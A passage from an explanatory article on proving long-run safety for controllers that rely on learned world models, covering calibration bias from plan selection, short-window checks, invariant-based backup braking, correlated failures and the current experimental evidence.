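Acting on the predictions also changes the distribution. Wang and colleagues warn that good calibration on average doesn't guarantee good calibration for the plans a system selects. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that each have a true risk of 5%, using independent estimates with a standard error of one percentage point. The lowest estimate will be about 2.5% on average, so the chosen plan will appear half as risky as it is. The engineer would have to measure calibration again with the planner in use.

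The main strength of this approach is that the world model doesn't have to be right, because poor rollouts only lead to wide error bars or vague predictions. The main drawback is that it needs data that include failures. Mao and colleagues used simulators partly because real recordings rarely contain enough safety violations, and labelling more than 10,000 images for the donkey car took them five to ten hours. Learning to predict a crash that happens once in 10,000 runs would require far more data.

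### Short windows and fresh observations

A system that observes the world every few steps may not need a 1,000-step forecast. The verifier can check a short window, let the system act, and repeat the check from the newly observed state. This stops errors in the predicted state from carrying over between windows.

The risk still accumulates. If each window has a 99.9% chance of being safe and the windows are independent, the chance that 1,000 windows are all safe is 0.999^1,000, or 37%. Raising this to 99% would require a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per window.

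The model is still biased over short windows. Suppose the tank is 10 degrees above its set point. The true chance that it will be more than 15 degrees above the set point ten steps later is 2.4%, but the faulty model gives 0.04%, so it greatly underestimates the risk when a warning matters most. However, a recording contains many short windows, so the engineer can measure and correct this error with much less data than long windows would require.

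A series of short-term safety checks can support a long-term guarantee if each check also shows that the system will be able to stay safe afterwards. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. Every half second, a monitor checks whether the car could drive on for another half second, or 10 metres, and still stop within the clear road ahead. The car continues if it could, and otherwise brakes immediately, which the previous check showed to be safe.

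By induction, the car never hits a stationary obstacle, however long it drives, even though no forecast extends beyond 4.5 seconds. The set of states from which it can still stop in time is an invariant: the car never has to leave it. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for self-driving cars. Monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system takes over if those assumptions are about to fail. The backup only has to satisfy a smaller core specification, and its world model makes weaker assumptions.

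The induction guarantees safety only if the backup is itself proven safe. On ice, the same car might brake at only 1 metre per second squared and need 200 metres to stop. Stopping may not be safe on a motorway, and an aeroplane in flight can't stop at all. Wang and colleagues also point out that replanning offers no protection if sensing, computing and acting take longer than the time available to intervene.

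An invariant also requires a limit on the size of disturbances. The tank's normally distributed noise could push it out of any finite range in a single step, so no finite range is invariant. The engineer has to assume a maximum disturbance or accept a small risk in each window, which accumulates over time. Wang and colleagues describe methods of both kinds. Li and Bastani's method checks that each command leaves a workable backup trajectory, and it provides high-probability guarantees for bounded disturbances. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter changes a command only if it can't establish that the system will meet its future constraints with the required probability.

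A backup that sometimes fails can still greatly reduce risk. Suppose 1 window in 1,000 goes wrong, and the backup rescues the system 99.9% of the time. The risk per window falls to 1 in a million, and the chance of getting through 1,000 windows safely rises from 37% to 99.9%. This assumes that the main controller and the backup fail for unrelated reasons. If one in ten of the original failures also disables the backup, for example because both use the same broken camera, the risk of an unrescued failure over 1,000 windows is almost 10%. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that the layers of protection use partly independent sensors and models.

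### The present evidence

The October 2026 review treats calibrated one-step predictions as insufficient evidence that long rollouts are safe. It recommends measuring how prediction-interval coverage, disagreement between models and predicted safety cost change with rollout length. It also recommends separate tests just before violations, since a model may detect that a scene is unusual and still predict the wrong braking distance with high confidence.

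Tests on physical systems have mostly covered individual parts of a guarantee. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues discuss, Domberg and Schildbach compared a world model's predictions with observations from a real quadcopter and identified unexpected forces on it. The experiment showed that a monitor can detect when the model no longer fits, but it did not show that a backup could then have saved the aircraft. Other groups have tested safety filters on a radio-controlled car and recovery policies on a robot avoiding obstacles.

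Updating the dynamics model can invalidate the error budget, the probability ranges, the conformal error bars and the safety margins of a filter, even if the model's average accuracy improves. Wang and colleagues recommend repeating the safety tests after each change, releasing updates gradually and keeping a version engineers can return to. They found little direct evidence on automatically recertifying systems whose world models change continuously.
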